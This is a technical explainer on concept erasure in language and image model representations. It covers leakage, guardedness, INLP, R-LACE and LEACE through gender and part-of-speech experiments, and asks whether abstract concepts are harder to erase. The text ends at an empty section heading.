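# Erasing concepts from neural representations, and whether abstract concepts are harder to erase

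## What erasing a concept means, and what makes a concept abstract

Concept erasure is a set of techniques for editing a neural network so that one chosen property of an input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, can no longer be inferred from the network's internal numbers, while all other information is preserved. Researchers call any such property a concept, and they have tried to erase grammatical categories, baldness in photographs, knowledge of Harry Potter, and sarcasm. Few studies have directly tested the intuition that more abstract concepts are harder to erase, and that intuition remains vague until "abstract" is defined.

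A language model cuts a sentence such as "The nurse finished her shift" into tokens (words or fragments of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below to compute a new list of numbers, a vector, for every token. That vector is the token's representation at that layer; researchers also call it an activation, a hidden state or an embedding. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports experiments on language and image models whose vectors held between 768 and 5,376 numbers each.

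Information about gender may be spread across many numbers in the list. To test whether the list as a whole carries it, a researcher collects many sentences labeled for gender, records their representations at one layer, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. If the probe does well on sentences it did not see in training, the representation carries information about the concept, but the model may not use it.

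### Leakage, surgicality and guardedness

An eraser is a function that takes a representation and returns an altered one. It has two competing aims, low leakage and high surgicality. Leakage is how well a newly trained probe can still predict the target concept, such as gender, after the edit. Surgicality is how well the edit preserves all other information. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since setting every vector to zero removes gender completely and leaving every vector unchanged preserves everything. *MUtE* (2026) describes the same trade-off in information-theoretic terms, as privacy against utility. Most methods have a setting that trades one aim for the other, so comparing them fairly means measuring how much leakage remains at a given level of damage to other information.

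The damage comes mostly from entanglement, the overlap between the target concept and others. Avitan and colleagues give two causes. One is correlation in the data. If most of the nurses in a collection of biographies are women, the vector directions that predict gender will also help predict profession. The other is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions, so that even features that are uncorrelated in the data share directions. Removing a shared direction harms both concepts.

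Surgicality is also the harder of the two aims to measure. Avitan and colleagues train probes for a set of control concepts and check how far the probes' performance falls after the erasure. But, as they point out, we usually don't know everything a representation encodes, so the controls are only a sample. Another approach is to keep the edit small. In *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of that name, Belrose and colleagues consider all edits of a certain simple form that defeat linear probes, and choose the one that moves the vectors least on average. The size of the edit is a reasonable proxy for damage, though a small change in the wrong direction could still damage a concept that nobody thought to check.

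When is a concept gone? Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, answer with the notion of guardedness: representations are guarded against a concept if no probe from a chosen family can beat the best constant guess, the guess that ignores the representation altogether. Write X for the representation, Z for the concept's label, h for the eraser and V for the family of probes. The eraser guards the concept to within a small tolerance ε if

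$$I_V(h(X) \to Z) \;=\; H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid h(X)) \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

H_V(Z) is the average error, measured as log loss, of the best constant guess. H_V(Z | h(X)) is the average error of the best probe in the family when it is given the edited vector. The difference measures how much the edited vector still helps the probe predict Z. Suppose half the sentences describe women and half describe men. The best constant guess then has an average loss of one bit per sentence. If the best linear probe on the edited vectors has a loss of 0.4 bits, 0.6 bits of information about gender remain. If its loss is also one bit, none remains by this measure.

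On a data set where 80% of the people are men, always guessing "man" is 80% accurate, so a gender probe with 80% accuracy may not have detected any information about gender.

The same formula covers linear and nonlinear guardedness for different choices of V, the family of probes. If V contains only linear probes, the requirement is fairly weak, and an eraser can meet it exactly by giving every class the same average vector. Widening V makes the requirement stricter. If V contains every possible probe, the quantity becomes the mutual information between the vector and the label, which is zero only if the vector contains no information about the concept.

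An example from Ravfogel and colleagues shows that data can be linearly guarded and still reveal a concept to a nonlinear probe. The points form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with women at the upper right and lower left and men in the other two. If the clusters are equally large and sit symmetrically around the centre, women and men have the same average position. No linear probe can then get a lower log loss than the best constant guess, so the data are linearly guarded. A linear probe can still gain accuracy, because a straight line that cuts off one corner puts three of the four clusters on the right side. A small nonlinear network can do better by learning which quadrants belong to which gender. "Erased" therefore always means erased for a certain kind of probe. *MUtE* calls general nonlinear erasure an open challenge.

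The probe that measures leakage must be trained from scratch on the edited vectors. An old probe has fixed weights, tuned to wherever the concept was easiest to find before the edit. If it relied on one direction and the eraser flattened that direction, the old probe is almost certain to fail, even though the same information may well remain in weaker form in other directions. Avitan and colleagues edit in many small rounds and retrain the probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can expose what the last edits left behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) applies the same rule to evaluation, training one new classifier on the erased vectors to measure leakage and another to measure how well the vectors still serve a useful task.

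### Where researchers erase, and why

Editing representations while the model runs does not change its weights (its learned parameters). The eraser is applied between two layers, or at the end of the network, and alters each vector passing through. *LEACE* also describes a version that does this at every layer in turn. With this kind of editing, a probe can measure leakage directly.

The alternative is to change the weights, so that the edited model can run without any added part. This is the usual method when the target is knowledge about a subject. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests such edits on two openly available language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by asking them questions about the erased subject. Accuracy falls much further when the model has to write an answer than when it picks one of four options, so a model that fails to produce a fact may still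 be able to choose it from a list. As a counterpart to the newly trained probe, the paper also fine-tunes the edited model on a few paragraphs about the subject and measures how much of the supposedly lost knowledge returns.

Erasure methods for image generators may change the weights or the internal representations, but both kinds are judged by whether the unwanted concept still appears in the images. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that compares five erasure methods, found that none fully eliminated a concept. Erased concepts often came back when the prompt described them without naming them. The generators also often got worse at drawing things that look similar to the erased concept, which is entanglement showing up in the output.

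These settings measure what is left of a concept in different ways, such as a probe's accuracy, a quiz score or the share of pictures that contain a cat, and these measures can't be converted into one another. That limits what anyone can conclude from comparing a concept erased from representations with another erased from weights.

Fairness was an early reason for erasing concepts. The hope is that if a classifier works from representations without gender in them, its decisions will not depend on gender. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier that chooses between two outcomes cannot reveal a linearly erased concept through its predictions. The guarantee fails with more than two outcomes. In the four-cluster example, a classifier with four labels can learn the four quadrants, and its predictions then reveal every person's gender, even though each vector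 it received was linearly guarded.

A second use is finding out what a model relies on. A successful probe shows only that a concept is present, so researchers remove the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore classes concept erasure as a form of ablation, which means disabling a part to learn what it did. A drop in performance may, however, come from collateral damage to an entangled concept. If nothing changes, the model may still be using traces of the concept that the chosen probes could not detect. *LEACE* notes that guardedness rules out use by the model only if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model.

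The remaining use is to remove something unwanted, such as toxic language or knowledge of a particular subject, as an end in itself. Low leakage matters most here, because someone may try to recover the concept.

### Three senses of "abstract"

Psychologists have the most developed measure of abstractness. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014), in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, asked more than 4,000 people in the United States to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They told raters that a word is concrete if people can experience what it refers to directly, through the senses or through action, so that the easiest way to explain it is to point or demonstrate. For example, one can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch, but explaining "justice" takes other words. The published list covers 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions,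 with about 25 raters for each. "Equality" scores 1.41 and "religion" 1.71. A copy of the data posted online as *concreteness ratings* gives 4.57 for "female", 4.45 for "male" and 4.69 for "bald".

These ratings are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Brysbaert and colleagues told their raters to consider all the senses, but the ratings mostly follow sight and touch. "Noisy" got 1.69, although people in another study rated it as very strongly associated with hearing. This is a problem for a concept like sarcasm, which people often recognise by tone of voice. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* (Pollock, 2017) also showed that for nearly every word in the middle of the scale, the average does not reflect the judgements people made. For example, an average of 3 can come from some raters choosing 1 and others choosing 5.

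Ambiguous words are another problem for concreteness ratings. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues warn in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings* that a rating for a word shown in isolation may blend its senses. A likely example is "race", which can mean ancestry or a contest. Because ratings generally lack context, Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues collected ratings for 5,814 verb-object phrases in three languages in *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?*.

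It is also unclear how much concreteness predicts, even for drawing, where it should matter. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ratings of concreteness and sensory experience with how consistently people draw 344 everyday concepts. Most of the correlations were low and not statistically significant; the exceptions involved touch and the use of the hands. The concepts came from a drawing game, so nearly all of them can be drawn, which probably narrows the range over which concreteness could have shown an effect.

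"Abstract" can also refer to height in a taxonomy. In this sense, "vehicle" is more abstract than "car" because it covers ferries and bicycles as well as cars. A general concept can still be concrete. "Human" has a concreteness rating of 4.93, and "vertebrate" and "feline" are both rated 4.38, although "vertebrate" is the more general category. More general concepts might be harder to erase because they cover more kinds of things, but that is a guess about how networks store categories.

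The last sense is distance from surface wording, meaning how much of a text and its context one must consider to identify the concept. A word's part of speech usually follows from the word and its immediate neighbours. Sarcasm belongs to a whole remark and can depend on the situation, as when someone says "Lovely weather" in a storm rather than on a sunny day. In *You Don't Say… Linguistic Features in Sarcasm Detection*, Ducret, Kruse and colleagues experimented on sarcastic tweets with and without their context. They found that context was crucial for prediction and that sarcastic tweets typically clash with their surroundings in sentiment or emotional load.

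This distance depends on the data as well as on the concept. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) studied single funny words in an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Several aspects of the words' funniness lined up with simple linear directions, although humour sounds as remote from wording as sarcasm. A probe trained on words like "nincompoop" and a probe trained on anecdotes would both be labelled "humour", but they would detect rather different things.

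### Where the concepts fall

In the table below, the numbers are measured ratings. The other entries apply each definition by judgement, and some could reasonably go another way.

| Target | Concreteness | Height in a taxonomy | Distance from the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a person in a text | high ("female" 4.57, "male" 4.45) | low: one trait of a person | small: pronouns often settle it |
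| Part of speech | low: nothing to point at | high: "noun" covers tables and theories | small: a word and its neighbours |
| Race of a text's author | unclear: the word is ambiguous | middle: covers many groups | middle: hints spread over the wording |
| Baldness in a photograph | high ("bald" 4.69) | low: one visible trait | small: visible in the picture |
| Harry Potter | none: the list excludes proper names | lowest: one individual | large: many facts in many wordings |
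| Violence in a picture | mixed: visible in each case, hard to point at in general | high: covers many kinds of act | middle: depends on the whole scene |
| Negation | low | high: applies to any statement | small: often the single word "not" |
| Sentiment | low | high: covers any opinion | middle: some words carry it, context can reverse it |
| Entailment (one sentence following from another) | low | high: holds between statements on any subject | large: needs both sentences |
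| Humour | low | high: covers puns, satire and slapstick | varies with the data |
| Sarcasm | low | middle: one kind of figurative language | large: needs the situation |
| Hypotheticality (describing something as merely supposed) | low | high: applies to any event | middle: "if" and "would" often mark it |

The scales disagree often enough to matter. Part of speech is about as abstract as a concept can be on the first two scales and close to the least abstract on the last. Harry Potter is the least abstract target in the table by taxonomy, yet what a model has stored about him is scattered over a great many sentences. Even gender rates as more abstract if one rates the category instead of its members, because nobody can point at gender in general the way they can point at a woman.

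Some comparisons are therefore more informative than others. If baldness were easier to erase than sarcasm, we would learn little about which sense of abstractness matters, since sarcasm is more abstract in every sense. Part of speech and sarcasm are a more useful pair because both are low in concreteness but they differ sharply in distance from wording. If the two data sets were otherwise comparable, a large gap in leakage would be hard to attribute to concreteness. "Car" and "vehicle" would be a similarly useful pair for testing the effect of taxonomic height.

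## Gender: removing one direction after another

Gender is one of the least abstract targets in the table above, and it was an early test case for concept erasure. The first attempts worked on word vectors from an older kind of model, which gives each word one fixed vector. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so arithmetic can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that vectors trained on Google News articles also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

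### Subtracting a gender direction

To find where gender sat in the vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of their variation. They called this the gender direction, g. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g and rescaled the rest to length one:

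$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Words like "queen", which have a gender by definition, kept it. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

They then generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten crowd workers about each one. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and in 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

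This looked like success on both leakage and surgicality, but the leakage test was weak. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, half male and half female, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched gender for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 88.88% accurate on the edited vectors, compared with 98.25% on the originals.

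They think this happens because subtracting g leaves most distances between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its gender association can be inferred from those neighbours. The tests used only the most stereotyped words, so gender is probably harder to recover for an average word than the results suggest. They still show that much of the gender information was stored outside the gender direction, even though that direction was a good way to measure bias.

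### Training against an adversary

Another approach builds the erasure into training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on harmless tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier made the prediction from that vector. At the same time, they trained an adversary, a second classifier that predicted the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. Each training step adjusted the encoder to lower the main classifier's error and raise the adversary's.

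The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which was chance because the data were balanced. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its vectors. In the experiment they analysed most closely, where the hidden attribute was race, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new classifier 56.0%. For gender, new classifiers scored 58.5%, compared with 60.1% on vectors from a network trained without an adversary, so the adversarial training had removed very little gender information.

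New classifiers could recover gender even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, so the problem was not just a failure to generalize to new tweets. Using a larger adversary, giving it more weight, or using several at once reduced the leakage somewhat. Five adversaries reduced it to about four points above chance, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

### Iterative nullspace projection

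Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, went back to subtracting directions but let trained probes choose them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender. Its weights form a vector w, which is the direction the probe relies on. Scale w to length one.
2. Remove the part of every vector x that lies along w, by replacing x with x − (w·x)w.
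3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. If it still beats the best constant guess, return to step 2 with the new probe's direction.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each and the first probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). For x = (2, 1), the score is w·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of x along w is therefore 2w = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score for this new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Doing the same subtraction for every other vector also gives a score of zero, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. The set of vectors that score zero is the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

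A second vector, (0, 2.5), also has a score of 2, and the same step moves it to (−1.2, 0.9). The two vectors are 2.5 apart both before and after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that one projection changes the distance between any two vectors by no more than the difference between their scores, so two words with equally strong male associations stay the same distance apart.

In this toy case a second round would leave nothing, because the vectors have only two dimensions. Real vectors have hundreds. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so a later round does not bring back what an earlier one removed.

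On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, although nonlinear probes could still recover gender. After ten rounds of INLP, which uses probes to choose the directions, a linear probe scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs. Some of the problem that Gonen and Goldberg had found remained, since the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

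### Gender in biographies

A more realistic test used short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web for *Bias in Bios* (2019). Each biography is labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The share of women varies by profession, so gender and profession are correlated in the data. The INLP experiments used 393,423 biographies and several kinds of representation, including vectors from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. A linear classifier then predicted each person's profession from the vector.

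After 300 rounds of INLP on the BERT vectors, the classifier's accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Within a profession, the classifier had identified the profession correctly more often for one gender than the other, and INLP cut the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095. Each round trained its probe on biographies from a single profession, chosen at random, because gender might otherwise have become undetectable in the data as a whole but stayed detectable within a profession, such as among nurses.

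In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) ran INLP on the biographies again and also measured gender accuracy. They used BERT both without further training ("frozen") and after further training on the profession task ("fine-tuned"). The table gives accuracy in percent and includes R-LACE, a method the paper introduced.

| Edit | Gender, frozen | Profession, frozen | Gender, fine-tuned | Profession, fine-tuned |
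|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 85.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 93.5 | 85.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 53.0 | 85.0 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 85.1 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 54.3 | 85.0 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5 | 30.0 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

Removing one direction with INLP hardly affected the gender probe's accuracy. Removing a hundred reduced it to chance. Profession accuracy then fell by about seven points in the frozen model but barely changed in the fine-tuned one, so the side effects of erasing gender depended on the model as well as on the concept. Fine-tuning had probably made profession so prominent in the vectors that removing many directions did not erase it.

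The same experiments included versions of BERT fine-tuned against an adversary. New linear probes recovered gender from these versions with more than 99% accuracy, so the adversarial training failed much more badly than Elazar and Goldberg had found with tweets.

### One direction instead of a hundred

R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, turns erasure into a game between a probe and a projection. The researcher first fixes k, the number of directions to remove. The probe's weights θ are then set to make its error as small as possible, while the projection P is set to make that error as large as possible:

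$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n} \ell\big(z_n,\ \sigma(\theta^{\top} P x_n)\big)$$

Here x_n is the representation of the nth text, z_n is its gender label, σ turns the probe's score into a probability, and ℓ is the error on that text. This is a minimax game in which the only move allowed against the probe is to remove k directions, which makes the problem much easier to handle than adversarially training an entire encoder.

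Standard optimisation methods work best on sets that contain the average of any two of their members, but the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages (hence "relaxed" in its name), alternating small updates to the probe and the projection. In practice, the result is close to a true projection.

The advantage over INLP is that fewer directions are removed. In each round, INLP removes the direction that best predicts gender, which is not, in general, the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for linear regression, where the direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. With two labels, this direction runs from the average vector for women to the average vector for men. Projecting out this direction makes the two averages equal, which is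 enough for linear guardedness.

In the frozen model, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced gender prediction to chance and lowered profession accuracy by only 0.3 points. One direction was also enough on word vectors, where INLP had not reached chance after removing twenty. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. For each of six attributes, including baldness, glasses and smiling, removing one direction left a linear probe less than one point more accurate than the best constant guess.

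The number of directions removed does not explain all of INLP's damage. Removing a hundred directions with R-LACE lowered the frozen model's profession accuracy by only about two points, compared with seven for INLP. INLP's later probes can only use the faint traces of gender that are left, and many of those may be traces of profession.

### Probes that rely on other concepts

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that this problem begins with the first probe. A gender probe was already well known to use profession if doing so improves its accuracy. They proved that, under certain conditions, the probe uses profession even when the gender features alone would give 100% accuracy.

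Common training methods place the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If profession also separates those examples by gender, putting some weight on profession increases that distance, so the trained probe will include profession.

The numbers from the INLP example can be reused to illustrate the consequences. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for profession, positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second stands for gender. An ideal gender probe would use the direction (0, 1), but because profession and gender are correlated, the trained probe uses (0.6, 0.8). Two surgeons of different genders start at (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projecting out the probe's direction moves the first to (−0.32, 0.24) and the second to (1.6, −1.2). A classifier that looked only at the first number would have called both of them surgeons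 before the edit. Afterwards it would call the first a nurse, so the attempt to erase gender would introduce a gender bias that the classifier didn't have before.

Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the final classifier after INLP, which may repair some of this mixing but cannot restore a direction that INLP has removed. Kumar and colleagues also showed that the vectors usually shrink with each round, so enough rounds can destroy everything in them. In experiments on four data sets, INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation between task and concept grew, and in the end the main classifier was guessing at random.

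The original INLP paper contains similar evidence. In one experiment, INLP erased race from representations of tweets used to predict sentiment, with two dialects of English standing in for race. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop was intended, since the original classifier had probably been using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 75% on balanced data, so INLP seems to have removed more than the shortcut.

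Several later methods address parts of the criticism. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes Mean Projection, which removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. On word vectors, this single step blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network as its probe and moves each vector in a direction calculated for that vector, so the set as a whole does not lose dimensions. It still depends on a probe, and the probe can still pick up profession. *LEACE* needs no probe and is not restricted to orthogonal projections such as INLP and Mean Projection, which are generally not the least damaging edit.

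Two definitions of success still conflict. Kumar and colleagues want an eraser to remove only the features that would change if the person's gender changed, and to leave profession alone. But profession predicts gender in these data, so a guarded representation must lose some information about profession too. A better algorithm can avoid unnecessary damage, but it cannot avoid this loss without giving up the guarantee.

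### Why gender is a favourable target

Gender has only two labels in these data sets. The average representations for two labels always lie on one line, so removing a single direction is enough to stop linear probes from recovering any two-label concept. A concept with more labels has more averages to make equal and may need more directions removed. R-LACE's success with one direction is therefore not evidence that gender is easy to erase because it is concrete.

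Gender also has explicit cue words. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to simple word counts from the biographies, the four words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". Tweets usually contain no such clues about their author. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict gender from tweets and reached only 67.7% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 99.3% on the biographies. The networks differed as well as the texts, but the gap suggests that the same concept can be much more closely tied to specific words in some texts than in others.

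Finally, the labels are unusually reliable. For the tweets, annotators consulted the LinkedIn profiles of 436 users, judged gender from names and photographs, and discarded unclear cases. For the word vectors, the labels came from the vectors themselves, using the difference between "he" and "she", which helps explain why a linear probe was 100% accurate before erasure. An eraser trained on noisier labels would estimate the direction to remove less accurately. Noisier labels would also lower any probe's measured accuracy, making the remaining leakage look smaller than it was.

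## Part of speech: erasure in closed form

Part of speech is a harder test than gender because it has a dozen or more labels instead of two and is one of the least concrete targets in the table above. Researchers also erase it for a different reason. A language model's ability to tell nouns from verbs is harmless, but linguists want to know whether the model relies on that difference when it predicts words.

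### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied this question in BERT, a model trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence. BERT predicts the word at each position from its final representation of that position. The paper used INLP, which removes one probe's directions after another, to erase a property from these final representations, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

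In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time. The table gives results for six properties, with accuracies in percent.

| Erased property | Labels | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 41 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
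| Part of speech, fine tags | 45 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 12 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity (person, place and so on) | 19 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A model does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode. A linear probe recognised the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but erasing this information did not harm the model's performance. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts reduced accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends instead reduced it to 56.2%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage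 from erasure, although six is a small sample.

The random directions are a control, because almost any edit does some harm. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased information by attaching the correct tag to each edited vector and retraining the last step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse tags, so the missing tags could account for the loss. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which means INLP had also destroyed other information.

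Another problem with the table is that accuracy always fell more when INLP removed more directions. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Each round of INLP can remove one direction per label, so erasing a property with many labels tends to reduce accuracy more, whether or not BERT relies on that property. A fair test needs an eraser that removes only what is necessary to erase the property.

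### When linear probes must fail

*LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, shows exactly how much an eraser must remove. A linear probe can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector.

The condition can also be written in terms of covariances. Let X be the representation of a word, and let Z have one entry per label, so that Z_j is 1 if the word has label j and 0 otherwise. The cross-covariance matrix Σxz has a row for every number in the vector and a column for every label. Its entries are

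$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) \;=\; P(Z_j = 1)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z_j = 1] - E[X_i]\big).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the average for class j and the average for all words. Every label occurs in the data, so P(Z_j = 1) is never zero. The entries of Σxz are therefore all zero exactly when these differences are all zero.

If nouns, verbs and all other classes have the same average vector, a linear probe can't achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. The probe's scores are weighted sums, so its average score for nouns equals its score at the nouns' average vector, and the same holds for every other class. Log loss is convex, so the average loss over many scores is never lower than the loss at their average. The probe would therefore do at least as well if every word's vector were replaced by the average for its class. Because those averages are all the same, the probe would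 then make the same guess for every word.

Conversely, suppose one number in the vector is higher on average for nouns than for words in general. A probe that makes the best constant guess can add a small weight on that number, so that the noun score rises with it. As the weight increases from zero, log loss initially falls at a rate equal to the covariance between the number and the noun label. If the covariance is not zero, a small enough weight of the same sign therefore lowers the loss. So if the probe cannot improve on the constant guess, every number in the vector must have zero covariance with the noun label.

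LEACE uses edits of the form r(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Such an edit turns the cross-covariance Σxz into AΣxz, so it defeats linear probes exactly when A maps every column of Σxz to zero. The columns point from the overall average towards the class averages. Because each word has exactly one label, the columns add up to zero, so k labels give at most k − 1 independent directions. For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

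The condition involves only class averages, so it is the same for nouns, gender and sarcasm. Given enough labelled examples to estimate those averages, an eraser can defeat linear probes for any concept with k classes by removing at most k − 1 directions. If abstract concepts are harder to erase, the reason must be the other information those directions carry, what nonlinear probes can still find, or how well the labels fit the concept.

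### The smallest edit

Many matrices meet the condition, including the one that sets every vector to zero. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) flattens the columns of Σxz with an orthogonal projection, which drops the part of each vector along those directions and leaves the rest as it was. With two labels this is the same as Mean Projection. LEACE instead chooses the A and b that minimise the average squared distance between each vector and its edited version. The result is

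$$r(x) \;=\; x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the representation of one word, and μ is the average representation of all words.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse of the square root of Σxx, where Σxx holds the covariances between the numbers in the vector.
- W⁺ reverses W. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions in which the data do not vary.
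- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣxz. It keeps the part of a whitened vector that correlates with the label and drops everything else.

The formula reads from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the data. Multiplying by W stretches and squeezes the data until they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ returns this part to the original scale. LEACE subtracts the result from x.

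Whitening matters because the numbers in a representation are correlated with each other. Suppose one number carries information about part of speech, but also rises and falls with a second number that carries none. Deleting the first number loses information that the second could partly restore. In whitened data, no direction helps to predict another linearly, so dropping the label's directions loses nothing that the others could restore. After un-whitening, LEACE has in effect replaced each original number with its best linear prediction from the parts of the vector that do not correlate with the label.

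The best prediction for each number doesn't depend on the others, so the same edit is the smallest however one weights the numbers when measuring distance. The edit can be computed from averages and covariances without training, which is what "closed form" means here. On the biographies from the gender experiments, Belrose and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

### A worked example

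Take vectors of two numbers and a label z that is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, with both equally common. Let x₂ be +1 or −1 at random, let e be another random ±1, and let x₁ = x₂ + z + e. All the averages are zero, and the covariances are

$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{xz} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With only two classes, one column is enough to encode the label. Nouns average (1, 0) and verbs average (−1, 0), so a linear probe can use x₁ to tell them apart. SAL removes the direction (1, 0), which turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). The average squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 3.

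For LEACE, the whitening matrix and the label's direction after whitening are approximately

$$W \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.27 \\ -0.27 & 1.19 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\Sigma_{xz} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 \\ -0.27 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening moves a noun at (3, 1) to about (1.69, 0.38). The part of this vector along the label's direction is about (1.31, −0.54). Un-whitening turns that part into (2, 0), and subtracting it from (3, 1) leaves (1, 1).

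For any point (x₁, x₂), LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), which leaves (x₂, x₂). The average squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 3 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Both edits give nouns and verbs the same average, (0, 0). LEACE makes the smaller change because x₂ is uncorrelated with the label but correlated with x₁, so x₂ can replace part of what x₁ contained.

### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

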